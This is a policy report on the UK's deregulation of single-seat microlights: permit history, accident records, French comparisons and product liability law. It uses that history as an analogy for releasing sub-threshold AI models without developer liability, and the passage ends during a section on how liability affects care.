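# Owner responsibility for UK single-seat microlights, and whether AI models below a threshold could be released without developer liability

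## How UK single-seat microlights became the owner's responsibility

A microlight is a small, slow aeroplane with one or two seats. In the United Kingdom, a two-seat microlight needs a Permit to Fly, which certifies that the authorities have accepted the aircraft as airworthy. Single-seaters within set limits of mass and speed are exempt, the lightest since 2007 and the rest since 2014. No official approves the design, inspects the construction or checks the upkeep, and the owner decides whether the aircraft is fit to fly. British pilots call these aircraft SSDRs, short for single-seat deregulated.

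Governments face a similar choice over AI models. Laws tend to place their heavier duties on the largest or most capable models, which leaves open how to treat the rest. One possibility is to treat models below some threshold like single-seat microlights, so that developers could release them without asking permission and responsibility would pass from the developer to the user.

That proposal mixes prior approval with liability, which the law treats separately. Prior approval is official permission that a maker or owner must obtain before selling or using a product. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. A state can drop prior approval and still keep liability, as it does for most consumer goods. A stepladder doesn't need a licence before it goes on sale, but if it collapses, the manufacturer may have to compensate the person who fell.

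The UK stopped requiring prior approval for single-seat microlights. When the regulator announced plans in August 2013 to widen the scheme, the aviation magazine FLYER (2013) reported that accountability for airworthiness would remain with "the aircraft designer, builder and owner". An AI rule that also freed developers from liability would go further than the UK did in aviation, so its supporters would need evidence from elsewhere.

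### Airworthiness and the Permit to Fly

Airworthiness is the fitness of an aircraft's design, construction and condition for safe flight. It depends partly on the type, such as whether the designer made the wing strong enough, and partly on the state of the individual aircraft at the time of flight, such as whether a cable has frayed.

The UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), judges microlight types mainly against a design code, British Civil Airworthiness Requirements (BCAR) Section S. The code covers handling in flight, structural strength, construction, engine, propeller and equipment. According to the CAA's *Reforming the microlight aeroplane category* (2021), it also contains operating limits, such as maximum mass and stalling speed, and acceptable ways for designers to show compliance. Manufacturers of factory-built microlights apply to the CAA for type approval, while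 amateur builders work through a membership body, either the British Microlight Aircraft Association (BMAA) or the Light Aircraft Association (LAA).

Each aircraft then needs its own Permit to Fly. The permit does not expire, but it is valid only with a current Certificate of Validity, which lasts at most a year. The BMAA issues this certificate to aircraft in its care after an inspection. In its *Guide to Airworthiness* (2022), the BMAA acknowledges that the inspector examines only the parts within easy reach, and that an aircraft that is sound on the day may not stay sound for the rest of the year. It tells members that the upkeep of a permit aircraft is legally "purely an owner responsibility". An SSDR owner therefore has the same responsibility for upkeep, but without the yearly inspection or an approved design.

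The lack of an approved design matters because the CAA's working definition of airworthiness for permit aircraft partly depends on one. The definition, which the BMAA reproduces, is a checklist of twelve items. Any owner could apply some of them to any machine, such as recording flying hours and correcting known defects. Others require that the aircraft match its approved type and that someone with authority has approved every modification. An owner whose aircraft belongs to no approved type can check it only against the designer's word and his or her own judgment.

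Even the full permit is a light requirement by aviation standards. Airliners hold a certificate of airworthiness that meets the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, and their makers work under detailed rules known as Part 21. Microlights are outside that system. Their approval is national and gives no automatic right to fly over other countries, and the CAA describes its design and production rules for them as "considerably less onerous" than Part 21. The UK therefore removed a light national scheme for single-seaters, not full international type certification.

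### From loose control to permits, 1980 to 1985

Britain's early microlight pilots needed very little permission to fly. The BMAA's history of the sport describes a rush of American imports around 1980 and 1981, until nearly every important US make was on sale in Britain. The first imports were all single-seaters, because American pilots at the time needed a licence only to carry a passenger. Like other aircraft, microlights came under the Air Navigation Order 1980, the main body of British flying rules. But a trade minister told the Commons in July 1982 that the CAA had issued temporary exemptions from parts of the Order while it considered what controls would suit them (Hansard, 1982).

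Other countries were stricter. Norway banned trikes, in which the pilot sits in a three-wheeled carriage under a hang-glider wing, and West Germany banned two-seaters. The BMAA recalls that Australian pilots could not cross a tarmac road or climb above 300 feet.

In 1982, Britain began requiring microlight owners to register their aircraft and, from 1 September, pilots to hold a licence. Ministers said in Hansard's *Microlight Aircraft* (1982) that the register listed 978 microlights by 11 November, and that they did not want to impose undue restrictions. The case for examining the aircraft as well as the pilots was already strong, because the CAA had grounded one type, the Scorpion, after three structural failures in the air. Lord Cockfield, the trade secretary, still hesitated. He told the Lords that December that microlighting was a hazardous sport and that young men would always take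 up hazardous sports, and he spoke of "a very careful line" between overregulating the sport and taking reasonable precautions (Hansard, 1982).

The CAA published a provisional Section S in March 1983. The numbered Issue 1 dates from April 1995, according to the CAA's *British Civil Airworthiness Requirements Section S* (2003). The permit requirement came in over a year, on a timetable a minister gave in Hansard's *Microlight Aircraft* (1983). It applied to new types with an empty weight above 70 kg from 1 July 1983, to newly built examples of existing types from 1 January 1984, and to every microlight above 70 kg from 1 July 1984.

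Single-seaters of 70 kg or less, flown for private purposes, stayed exempt. The later deregulation therefore raised an existing weight threshold. The sub-70 kg class still exists, but the CAA no longer counts it as microlight flying, and its pilots need neither a licence nor formal training.

The pilots' association had expected regulation and wanted to run as much of it as possible itself, because it feared CAA officials would have little patience for the sport's peculiarities. Ministers agreed. One told the Commons in June 1984 that they intended the sport to regulate itself as far as possible, so the CAA would issue permits to aircraft that the BMAA's technical officer recommended. But neither the association nor the manufacturers could gather enough technical staff in time, and the CAA had to let owners carry on under temporary exemptions, which it hoped to end on 1 January 1985 (Hansard,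 1984). By late July 1984, sixteen months after publishing the code, the CAA had approved two types of microlight and granted four individual permits, according to Hansard's *Microlight Aircraft Airworthiness* (1984).

The market also suffered. The BMAA describes 1983 as a year of turmoil when few students began training and hardly anyone bought a new microlight, though it blames much of this on pilot licensing. Approval took a lot of time and required engineers, who were scarce, and the smallest manufacturers had the least of both. People made similar complaints thirty years later, when the rules were up for removal.

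### The exemptions of 2007 and 2014

After its slow start, the permit system governed microlights for about two decades. At the end of April 2007, the CAA exempted the lightest single-seaters. To qualify, an aircraft without pilot and fuel had to weigh less than 115 kg and have a wing loading (weight divided by wing area) of no more than 10 kg per square metre. An aircraft close to the weight limit therefore needed about 11.5 square metres of wing. On 23 May, the day the BMAA heard of its first deregulated aircraft, FLYER (2007) reported that hundreds might qualify, most of them lighter flexwings. Many would leave the permit system as their existing permits ran out.

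The government wrote the exemption into law that December. *The Air Navigation (Amendment) (No. 2) Order 2007* (2007) came into force on 31 January 2008. According to the accompanying *Explanatory Note*, small single-seat microlights no longer need a certificate of airworthiness or a permit.

Six years later the CAA proposed to do the same for every single-seat microlight. It announced the plan on 30 August 2013 and held a public consultation that ran until 1 November, according to FLYER (2013). Under the proposal, anyone could design and build such an aircraft, privately or as a business, without oversight from the CAA or either association.

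The exemption followed on 28 May 2014. It covered aeroplanes designed to carry one person, with a stalling speed of no more than 35 knots and a maximum take-off mass of no more than

- 300 kg for a landplane,
- 315 kg for a landplane with a recovery parachute, which can lower the whole aircraft to the ground,
- 330 kg for a floatplane or amphibian.

The UK had once let single-seat microlights weigh up to 390 kg, and amateur-built landplanes that held a permit before 1 January 2003 could keep that limit. FLYER (2014) reported that owners who wanted to use the exemption immediately had to send the CAA a declaration.

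The 2007 and 2014 weight limits are not directly comparable, because the 115 kg of 2007 was the weight of an empty aircraft, while the 300 kg of 2014 includes the pilot and fuel. The BMAA's leaflet *Single-Seat Microlights* (2018) gives the example of a Pegasus Quantum, a two-seater that an owner might convert. It weighs 195 kg empty, and with an 85 kg pilot it can take 20 kg (28 litres) of fuel before it reaches 300 kg. Assuming that pilot and fuel weight, the limit on empty weight rose from 115 kg to about 195 kg, or by about 70 per cent.

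Stalling speed, the speed below which the wing can no longer hold the aircraft up, replaced wing loading as the second test. For a given shape of wing, it rises with the square root of the wing loading, so both tests largely measure how slowly the aircraft can fly and land. The limit of 35 knots is about 40 miles an hour. The BMAA explains that to measure stalling speed properly, a pilot loads the aircraft to its maximum mass with the balance at its least favourable, lowers full flap, lets the engine idle and loses speed at roughly one knot per second until the aircraft stalls. The law specifies calibrated airspeed, which is the instrument reading corrected for errors in the instrument and its installation.

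No official carries out that test on an SSDR. The pilot must make sure the aircraft fits the definition, and the BMAA warns buyers of imported machines that manufacturers' figures for weight and stall speed can be "wildly optimistic". An aircraft that is too heavy or has too high a stall speed falls outside the exemption, even if its owner doesn't know.

### Into permanent law, and up to 2026

The CAA (2014) issued the exemption as a stopgap, so that owners and manufacturers could benefit before the government amended the Air Navigation Order. The British Gliding Association (2015) told its members to expect the permanent change in 2015, but it came a year later, in article 33 of the Air Navigation Order 2016.

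Published dates for the reform vary. The extension to all single-seat microlights began as an exemption in May 2014 and became permanent law in 2016. The CAA has written that it created the SSDR concept in 2016, which is the correct date for the permanent rule, but owners had by then been flying under earlier rules for nine years. Some accounts give 2017, apparently because an online encyclopedia describes the change as complete "by 2017".

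The 2016 text exempted single-seat microlights but left the mass limit to the general definition of a microlight, so any change to that definition would have changed the exemption as well. In 2021 the government raised the general limit to 600 kg for approved designs. It also gave SSDRs their own definition in *The Air Navigation (Amendment) Order 2021* (2021), in force from 19 August of that year. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Air Navigation (Amendment) Order 2021* (2021) gives the purpose as retaining the aircraft's current status. The definition keeps the 2014 limits on mass and stalling speed, and the exemption applies only to non-commercial flights.

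The amendment also restored the option of official approval. Between 2016 and 2021, owners could not get it for a single-seat microlight because the exemption covered the whole class. A manufacturer can now put a heavier single-seater through the permit system.

The definition was still unchanged on 20 January 2026, when the CAA repeated it in full in its *Noise Exemption for Microlight Aeroplanes* (2026). Other recent changes concern pilots and routes, and none of them brings back a check on the aircraft. Owners may fly SSDRs abroad under a general exemption if the other country permits it, according to the BMAA's *SSDR Non-UK Airspace*. The licensing changes of October 2025 include a "Single Seat Only" rating, whose holders may fly only SSDRs and may not fly a two-seater even with the other seat empty (BMAA, *CAA Licensing Review changes from October 1st 2025*). From 1 November 2026, under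 the CAA's *Licensing & training simplification* project, microlight pilots also renew their ratings on the same terms as pilots of other light aeroplanes.

### The reasons for deregulation

The CAA's central reason was the small risk to people outside the aircraft. Looking back in 2021, it wrote that analysis and consultation had led it to conclude that single-seat microlights posed "an acceptable third-party risk", small enough to make airworthiness regulation unnecessary. A third party is someone harmed by an activity they chose no part in, such as a person in a garden under the flight path. The pilot does not count as one, and a single-seat aircraft carries no passengers. A microlight could therefore pose an acceptable third-party risk and still be quite dangerous to its pilot.

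This way of thinking predates the consultation. In 2012 the CAA and a dozen flying organisations reviewed the regulation of recreational aviation, in a paper the CAA (2014) later released under freedom of information law. Its principles were "first and foremost" the protection of uninvolved third parties, then regulation in proportion to the risks that flyers accept, personal responsibility for safety, and room for the sector to grow. The reviewers had trouble deciding who counts as a third party. A bystander with no connection to the flying clearly did, but passengers and spectators might know enough about the risk to accept some of it, and the paper suggested that their level of protection could vary accordingly.

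The idea gained political support in the spring of 2013, when the government ran a "Red Tape Challenge" on general aviation (non-airline flying) that drew 330 substantive comments. In its reply, the CAA (2013) adopted "Deregulate wherever possible" as a guiding principle and listed the airworthiness of small microlights among the areas where it was free to act because European Union law imposed no obligation.

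That legal freedom helped to determine the weight limit. The CAA deregulated single-seat microlights up to 300 kg, the upper limit of the category that the EU had left to national authorities. The British Gliding Association supported the plan in a consultation email that the CAA (2014) later released, but complained that European rules left single-seat gliders unregulated only up to 80 kg empty, roughly 100 kg below the equivalent for powered aircraft. It is hard to see why an aircraft without an engine should need the tighter limit.

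FLYER reported that requests from industry and an internal CAA appraisal of the 115 kg class had prompted the proposal. The appraisal is the closest the official case comes to empirical evidence, but its support is limited. It covered about six years of flying by the lightest machines, and the CAA was using it to justify deregulating considerably heavier ones. The announcement gave no figures from it.

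The remaining arguments were about innovation and cost. In 2007 the BMAA hoped that designers would bring out new types more cheaply once they could skip certification, and expected a sharp rise in the number of powered parachutes. In 2013 Geoff Weighell of the BMAA said that the SSDR class "revitalises the roots" of the sport, while Graham Newby of the LAA welcomed a lighter regulatory burden. The gliding association thought that amateur designs might in time give Britain a larger part in the world market. The 2012 review had found that light aircraft manufacture had "all but vanished" in the UK and that many of the microlights still produced there were adaptations of foreign designs. The associations' members stood to gain from the change, however, and the associations gave no estimates of how many new aircraft or how much saving to expect.

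### What the UK removed and what it kept

The reform removed the requirements for a Permit to Fly, design approval, a yearly inspection and approval of modifications. The CAA has separately waived the noise certificate. Owners must still register the aircraft and display its marks, carry third-party insurance, fit a harness or belt and keep log books, and the pilot must hold a licence and obey the rules of the air. There is no minimum set of instruments, so a pilot may legally fly without an airspeed indicator, even though the aircraft's legal status depends on its stalling speed. The CAA can still stop any aircraft it considers unfit for flight.

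### The corresponding terms for AI models

An AI model of this kind consists largely of numbers, called weights, that its developer sets by training it on data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep the weights to themselves and let customers use the model over the internet, while others publish them for anyone to download. Models whose weights are published are called open-weight models.

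Lawmakers who sort models by size usually go by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, though a law can also sort them by capability. A sub-threshold model falls below the level of compute or capability at which a law imposes its heavier duties. The closest counterpart to an SSDR is a sub-threshold model with open weights, because the maker hands it over and the new holder can modify and use it without permission.

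## Accidents before and after the rules were lifted

The published figures show no rise in microlight deaths after the UK deregulated single-seaters, but a rise could easily go undetected. The whole microlight fleet has about two fatal accidents a year. Only some of these involve single-seaters, and the official totals do not count the deregulated aircraft separately.

### Deaths as the first rules came in

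Early official accident figures cover all microlights, both single-seat and two-seat, from 1981. A transport minister gave them in a written answer (Hansard, 1986), and the last row runs only to 21 November.

| Year | Deaths | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 1 | 1 |
| 1982 | 10 | 26 |
| 1983 | 5 | 24 |
| 1984 | 5 | 14 |
| 1985 | 5 | 13 |
| 1986 (part) | 2 | 16 |

Deaths halved between 1982 and 1983, to five a year. The fall came too early to credit to the Permit to Fly, which the CAA phased in between July 1983 and July 1984. By the end of that period the CAA had granted only four permits, so almost no microlights had passed the new checks when deaths fell.

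Licensing is a better candidate, because pilots had needed a licence since September 1982. People may also have flown less during the 1983 slump that the BMAA describes, and fewer beginners in the air would mean fewer deaths even if flying were no safer. The minister gave no flying hours, so nobody can work out a rate from his table.

The figures also fit poorly with an answer from December 1982, when another minister told the Commons that microlights had caused two deaths and three serious injuries in the previous six months (Hansard (1982)). If both answers are right, eight of that year's ten deaths came before mid-June, and the fall in deaths also began before licensing. The CAA may equally have learnt of more deaths later. The accident column is even less reliable, because the rules then required people to report only deaths and serious injuries.

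By November 1986 the CAA had also extended the airworthiness rules to machines under 70 kg, but that change came too late to explain much of the table.

### The record under permits

Microlight flying became far safer over the next two decades. The register listed 978 microlights in November 1982, so that year's ten deaths amount to about ten for every thousand aircraft. Between 2000 and 2009 the register listed about 4,000 on average, and 28 people died over the decade, or 0.7 a year for every thousand aircraft. Training, aircraft and regulation all changed in that time, and the totals don't show how much each change contributed.

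Guy Gratton, then the BMAA's chief technical officer, put the fatal accident rate for microlights at about one per 30,000 flying hours in *Flying microlight aircraft*, an article based on a 1999 talk. He considered this similar to the rate for general aviation overall. The CAA's *UK Safety Performance* (2011) reports 20 fatal microlight accidents in an estimated 1.115 million hours between 2000 and 2009, or one per 56,000 hours. That is 17.9 per million hours, compared with 10.6 for small conventional aeroplanes, 23.2 for gliders and 400 for gyroplanes.

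The same document describes each of the 20 accidents in about a line, which gives a rough idea of how many an airworthiness check might have prevented. Five descriptions mention the structure, the controls or the engine, and in one of those the engine had run out of fuel. Eleven describe a loss of control, a stall, an obstacle, bad weather or a collision. The other four don't indicate the cause.

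At least four of the 20 aircraft were single-seaters: a Rans S4, a Chaser S, a Sirocco and a Letov Sluka. Two of these had technical trouble. The Sluka's pilot reported control problems before it dived into the ground. The Sirocco's tailplane failed in flight near Ashby-de-la-Zouch in January 2004, making the aircraft uncontrollable. Its pilot had 9,475 flying hours, but only two on the type. *Midland Ultralights Sirocco 377GB, G-MNDW* (2004), a report by the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the government body that investigates crashes, notes that this was the second such failure. Single-seaters still needed a permit at the time, so official checks had not stopped the problem from recurring.

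Two of the four accidents were technical, a larger share than in the fleet as a whole. Four accidents are far too few to generalise from, but they are at least a reason not to assume that airworthiness hardly matters in single-seaters.

Owners already maintained their aircraft under the permit system, and Gratton described the yearly inspection as an independent audit of their work. Deregulation removed the audit, but owners continued to do the maintenance.

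### Accidents in deregulated aircraft

All six fatal microlight accidents that the CAA lists for 2007 to 2009 involved two-seat types, so the deregulated class had none in the first two and a half years after the 2007 exemption.

We can learn very little from this because the class was small. FLYER had reported in 2007 that hundreds of aircraft might qualify. If 300 did, and they were as dangerous as the average microlight, which had 0.5 fatal accidents a year per thousand aircraft, we would expect 0.4 fatal accidents by the end of 2009, and the most likely outcome was none. The small numbers also weaken the internal appraisal that the CAA relied on in 2013. Over six years, we would expect about 0.9 fatal accidents among 300 aircraft of average risk and 1.8 among 300 of twice the average risk, a difference too small for any appraisal to detect reliably.

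Later accident totals don't count SSDRs separately. The AAIB's *Annual Safety Review 2024* (2025), for example, opens by reporting ten fatal accidents that year, eight in light aircraft and two in gliders, without showing whether any of the eight involved an SSDR.

Flying hours may also have become harder to estimate. For small conventional aeroplanes, the CAA relies on figures that owners submit when they renew a certificate or permit. SSDR owners have no permit to renew, so if the CAA estimates microlight hours in the same way, deregulation removed a source of the data needed to judge its effects.

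That leaves individual investigations, which show how SSDR accidents happen but not how often.

#### A fatal accident without a known cause

On 20 June 2017 a Kolb FireFly crashed at Luffenhall in Hertfordshire, killing its pilot. The FireFly is an American kit aircraft with an open cockpit and a propeller behind the pilot. According to the AAIB's *Kolb FireFly, G-CEPN* (2018), the manufacturer supplies no flight manual, and each aircraft performs differently because amateurs build them.

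This aircraft had flown with a replacement engine of a different make since November 2011. The last entry in its log book records the loss of its propeller and reduction gear in flight in July 2013. The pilot continued to record maintenance in a notebook, and the last dated entry there is from March 2017.

The pilot was 71 and had flown 5,215 hours, including 342 in that type of aircraft. But he appeared not to have flown for more than six months, and investigators found no record of any flight with an instructor since he gained his licence in 1990.

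A security camera on a house recorded the last four seconds of the flight. The aircraft was flying level at about 120 feet, at 38 to 46 miles an hour over the ground, when it rolled sharply left and dived. The AAIB considered a stall highly unlikely because the aircraft was flying faster than its predicted stalling speed. It found no structural failure before impact, no engine defect and no fault that would have stopped the aircraft from responding to its controls. It could not say whether the pilot's lack of recent practice mattered, and it did not establish why the aircraft left level flight.

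Nothing in those findings suggests that a permit would have saved him, but the case shows how little is on file about an unapproved aircraft. Investigators relied on a magazine's flight test and the manufacturer's own description to judge how this one should have stalled.

#### Structure and engine failures

A flexwing microlight hangs under a wing like a hang-glider's, and the pilot steers by moving a bar connected to the wing by wires. In November 2023, the rear wires of a Flylight Nine came loose in flight over Derbyshire when their securing bolt fell out. The pilot landed safely on boggy ground, but once the wing stopped producing lift, it fell forward and its right side folded into the propeller.

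The AAIB's *Flylight Nine, G-CMRF* (2024) identifies the aircraft as an SSDR and a new design under trial. The manufacturer responded with a new bolt, a nut secured by a pin, revised drawings and an extra pre-flight check (AAIB, 2024). Design approval exists to catch faults like this before anyone flies the aircraft. It is impossible to say whether an examiner would have noticed this bolt, and approval can also miss faults, as it did with the Sirocco's tailplane.

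The front strut of a Chaser S came away from its mounting just after take-off from Mendlesham in Suffolk in July 2019. The pilot realised the structure was badly weakened and tried to turn back, but was too low and came down in crops beside the runway, suffering minor injuries (AAIB, 2020). By then the exemption covered every single-seat microlight, including older types such as the Chaser that had once needed permits.

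Engine failures can end harmlessly in such slow aircraft. The AAIB describes a Dragonlite Fox pilot who was still running in the engine when it stopped without warning in a climbing turn near Weymouth in September 2016. He chose a large, flat stubble field to land in.

#### Handling and unfamiliar types

A pilot landing an SD-1 Minisport at Meldreth in July 2016 felt the aircraft drop unexpectedly as it crossed the start of the runway. It landed heavily, but he was unhurt. He had flown the approach into a headwind of about 15 knots but found no wind on the ground, so he suspected a sudden change of wind with height (AAIB (2016)).

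Two summers later, a pilot flying a Chaser S for the first time landed in Kent and had trouble steering on the ground, partly because the cockpit had little room for legs and feet. The pilot overcorrected and the aircraft tipped over (AAIB, 2019).

Accidents like that one are common enough for the BMAA to warn its members about them. In *Alive is good*, Stuart Buchanan (2019) reviewed the microlight accidents of 2018 for the association's magazine. Three quarters happened during landing, and poor decisions by pilots explained a clear majority. Seven came from unfamiliarity with the aircraft, and in two of those the pilot was flying an SSDR for the first time. An instructor cannot come along in a single-seater, so Buchanan recommended a thorough briefing from someone who knows the type, and perhaps some time with an instructor in a light two-seater first.

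Experience of heavier aircraft can add to the danger. Gratton explained that a microlight slows down very quickly because it has little momentum and a lot of drag. If the engine of a typical light trainer fails at 80 knots and the pilot instinctively holds height, the aircraft loses about one and a half knots per second, so the pilot has more than 20 seconds to react before it stalls at 45 knots. A typical microlight starts at 45 knots, loses more than three knots per second and stalls at 25, so its pilot has about six seconds. Gratton wrote that very experienced pilots wrecked several "perfectly serviceable" microlights every year.

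An airworthiness inspection would not have prevented those crashes. If they are typical, deregulation could have affected only a minority of accidents, and any rise in deaths should have been modest. A modest rise is also the hardest to detect in the figures.

### The 2020 review

In 2019 the Department for Transport commissioned an independent review of recreational flying. Its chair, Geoffrey Podger, had a broader background in safety regulation. He wrote the report with Tony Rapson, who until recently had led the CAA's General Aviation Unit. Rapson knew the subject well, but one of his former unit's guiding principles was to deregulate where it could.

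Podger and Rapson (2020), in *UK Approach to Recreational General Aviation Safety*, listed the deregulation of single-seat microlights among the successes of the previous five years. They found no evidence that this and the other changes that began in 2014 had increased deaths. General aviation deaths averaged 32 a year from 1989 to 1998, 32.6 from 1999 to 2008 and 23.1 from 2009 to 2018. They added that "the time period between change and effect is currently very small", and recommended that the CAA keep watching the trend.

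Half of that last decade came before the 2014 changes. A larger problem is that the review's safety record excludes microlights, along with gliders, gyroplanes and balloons, according to a footnote. If the ten-year averages use the same data, as they appear to, deaths in SSDRs could have doubled without changing those averages. The review cites a separate count of fatal accidents by decade as further support, but that count also excludes microlights.

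The favourable trend may not have lasted. An undated feature in Flyer reports that the fatal accident rate in general aviation rose above its long-term trend over the preceding five years. That figure covers general aviation as a whole, so it is no better as evidence about SSDRs.

The review is therefore not a real test of the 2007 and 2014 exemptions. Podger and Rapson acknowledged part of the problem, writing that trends were hard to identify in so few accidents, and harder still when they split the total into groups such as gliders and microlights.

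### How large a rise would be noticeable

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose that the microlight fleet would be expected to have 20 fatal accidents in a decade, the number it had from 2000 to 2009, and that deregulation raises the total by 25 per cent, to 25.

The number of rare, independent events varies by chance, and the standard deviation (the usual size of that variation) is roughly the square root of the expected number. With 20 accidents expected, the standard deviation is about 4.5, so five extra accidents are about 1.1 standard deviations above expectation. Even if nothing had changed, there would be 25 or more fatal accidents in a decade about one time in six.

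By the common rule of thumb of two standard deviations, the total would have to reach about 29, a rise of about 45 per cent, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Detecting a 25 per cent rise by the same rule would require a period in which 64 fatal accidents were expected, which is 32 years at two a year.

This calculation makes the rise look more significant than it is, because it treats the 20 as a known underlying rate, when chance affected the first decade's total too. The yearly figures in that decade were 0, 3, 1, 2, 4, 1, 3, 4, 1 and 1. If we allow for chance in both decades, the change from 20 to 25 is only about three quarters of a standard deviation.

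The deregulated aircraft are also only part of the fleet. If single-seaters account for about four of the 20 expected fatal accidents and all five of the extra ones, their fatal accidents have more than doubled, from about four to nine. An analyst who saw only the fleet total rise from 20 to 25 could still attribute the increase to chance.

Counting single-seaters separately would help only a little. If four accidents were expected, there would have to be eight for the total to be two standard deviations above expectation. An analyst would also need to know the hours flown, because a popular reform could lead to more flying, and so more accidents, without making each flight more dangerous.

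There were no fatal microlight accidents in 2018, only the second such year since 2002, but Buchanan thought this was probably a statistical outlier. He put the average at about two fatal accidents a year, the same as in the decade before 2010. That average is consistent with deregulation having no effect on deaths, but also with a substantial rise in deaths in single-seaters.

### France under lighter control

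Accident rates are more reliable for France, which has more microlights and more accidents. In an interim study for the European Aviation Safety Agency, Thwaites, Roberts and colleagues (2010) compared fatal accidents per thousand microlights in eight European countries from 2000 to 2009. They excluded gyroplanes and helicopters, so the French and UK figures cover the same kinds of aircraft.

France had 147 fatal accidents in an average fleet of 6,303 aircraft, or 2.33 per thousand aircraft a year. The UK had 20 in a fleet of 4,011, or 0.50. The French rate was almost five times as high, and chance cannot explain a gap of that size.

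French airworthiness control, which also covered two-seaters, was much closer to the SSDR regime than to the British permit. Manufacturers declared that their designs met a code, and every two years owners declared that their aircraft were still fit to fly. Taken alone, this evidence suggests that owner responsibility is dangerous.

But France also required much less of its pilots. They could qualify after 10 to 15 hours of flying, compared with 25 in the UK. There was no national syllabus, and the licence lasted for life without any check on recent flying. Thwaites and colleagues found more accidents in the less regulated countries, especially those without a nationally approved training syllabus.

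The study's other results make airworthiness control look less decisive. Italy also had minimal state control over airworthiness, yet its rate was 1.43, lower than the 1.61 in the Czech Republic, where the light aircraft association ran a comprehensive approval system. Germany required design approval and had the highest rate, 2.69, though the researchers suspected that its fleet was larger than the records showed.

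A rate per aircraft also does not account for how much each one flies. British microlights averaged about 28 hours a year. If French microlights flew more, the difference in risk per hour would be smaller than the difference per aircraft.

It is also hard to check how many of the French accidents began with a mechanical fault. The BEA, France's accident investigator, adopted a policy of investigating every fatal microlight accident only in 2015, according to *Microlights*, its review of the reports it published in 2021. The 17 reports include some on paramotors, gyroplanes and an ultralight helicopter, so they can't be compared directly with the British figures.

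The French record is therefore a warning about loosening the rules for aircraft and pilots together. The UK relaxed only the aircraft rules, and an SSDR pilot still needs a licence.

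## What aircraft makers can be sued for, and what a US limit on liability did

The UK did not change liability law when it relaxed the rules for single-seat microlights. Compensation for accidents comes mainly under two statutes, passed in 1982 and 1987, which apply the same liability rules whether or not the aircraft has a permit.

The British accident record therefore can't show what happens when nobody can sue the maker. The closest evidence comes from the United States, where in 1994 Congress ended most claims against the makers of older light aircraft.

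### Claims against makers and sellers

A person hurt by a faulty aircraft can sue the maker or seller for negligence, but must prove that the firm failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. The *Consumer Protection Act 1987* adds strict liability, which applies without proof of carelessness if a defect in the product caused death, injury or more than £275 of damage to private property. Damage to the aircraft itself does not count, so the owner has to recover that loss in some other way, such as under the contract with the seller.

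Strict liability falls on the manufacturer, any firm that puts its own brand on the product, and any business that imports it for sale. Other dealers become liable only if they fail to tell the injured person who made, imported or supplied the product. A buyer who uses a British importer can therefore sue that importer, but someone who imports a microlight personally may have to sue a manufacturer abroad.

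The liability part of the 1987 Act covers "any goods" and does not exclude aircraft. Parliament had considered aircraft, since another part of the Act, which originally made it an offence to supply unsafe consumer goods, excluded all aircraft except hang-gliders.

A product is defective if its safety is "not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". A court considers how the maker marketed it, what instructions and warnings came with it, what people might reasonably do with it, and when the maker supplied it. A safer later model does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. The Act does not specify how much safety a buyer may expect of an aircraft that no official has approved. A maker could argue that a clear warning lowers the expectation, and a claimant could reply that a buyer may still expect the wings to stay on. The Act overrides any contract term or notice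 that limits this liability, so a maker could not avoid it by selling an SSDR "entirely at the owner's risk".

The Act allows several defences. The best known, the development risks defence, protects a producer who shows that, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, a maker of such products could not be expected to have discovered the defect. It might cover an unfamiliar kind of vibration in a wing of novel shape, but probably not a bolt that works loose, because engineers have long known how to secure bolts. The defence is most useful to makers of experimental designs, which deregulation was meant to encourage.

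A kit manufacturer is not liable for the builder's later mistakes. An amateur who sells a home-built aircraft outside any business, and not for profit, is not strictly liable but could still face a negligence claim. In 2020 the Civil Aviation Authority planned to let flying schools use amateur-built microlights that hold a permit, on condition that the original builder agreed in writing. Its *Comment response document* (2020) includes a proposal to warn builders that they "might be held in some way liable" after a training accident. If the builder refused or had disappeared, the school could not use the aircraft.

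Strict liability claims also have time limits. In England and Wales, the *Limitation Act 1980* (1980) gives a claimant three years from the injury, or from learning the relevant facts if that is later. The right to claim ends ten years after the producer supplied the product, even if the accident hasn't happened yet. Scotland's rules on prescription and limitation set the same ten-year limit.

Ten years is a short limit for a microlight. By December 2026, it had ended strict-liability claims over any aircraft its maker supplied before December 2016, including every single-seater already flying when the 2014 exemption began. A new part in an old aircraft has its own ten-year limit, because the Act treats a component as a product. Claimants who run out of time can in principle sue for negligence or breach of contract, but the solicitors Lunt and Samuel (2026) warn in *Product Liability and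 Safety 2026* that those claims may not be available in practice.

Even a claim made in time can fail for lack of proof. Investigators never established why the Kolb FireFly crashed at Luffenhall in 2017, and a family would have trouble proving a defect that investigators could not find. The Law Commission acknowledges in *Product liability* that claimants can struggle to prove both the defect and its effect. It is consulting until January 2027 on reforms that would keep the existing defences.

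### Inspectors and owners

Deregulation did leave accident victims with fewer people to sue. The Court of Appeal case *Perrett v. Collins and Others* (Lloyd's Law Reports, 1998) concerned a passenger injured in the crash of a kit aircraft whose propeller did not match its gearbox. The passenger sued the man who had assembled the aircraft, the inspector who had approved the work and the association that had certified it as fit to fly. The court held that the inspector and the association both owed the passenger a duty of care. Nobody inspects or certifies an SSDR, so a victim can sue only the maker, the seller and the owner.

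The owner is the first to pay for damage on the ground. Section 76 of the *Civil Aviation Act 1982* makes the owner strictly liable when an aircraft, or anything that falls from it, harms people or property below, so victims need not show that anyone was careless. They can lose this protection if their own negligence contributed to the damage. If someone hires the aircraft for more than 14 days without the owner's crew, the hirer is liable instead of the owner.

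The rule covers private flying, as a minister confirmed in Hansard (1987), and applies to large aircraft as well as small ones. People living near Great Hallingbury relied on it when they sued in December 2001 after an aircraft crashed near Stansted, according to a judgment published by Old Square Chambers (2020).

An owner who pays compensation can sometimes recover it from the manufacturer. Suppose a strut breaks because the manufacturer used weak metal, and the aircraft comes down on a gardener's greenhouse. The owner must compensate the gardener, but can recover the money from the manufacturer if the owner is liable only because of section 76 and the manufacturer is legally liable too. Both the owner and the manufacturer still have a financial reason to prevent the accident, although neither needs official approval.

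### How liability affects care

Economists treat liability partly as an incentive. Someone who will have to pay for an accident has a reason to spend money on preventing it, up to the point where the next precaution costs more than it is likely to save. That reason is weaker when someone else will cover the losses, an effect known as moral hazard.

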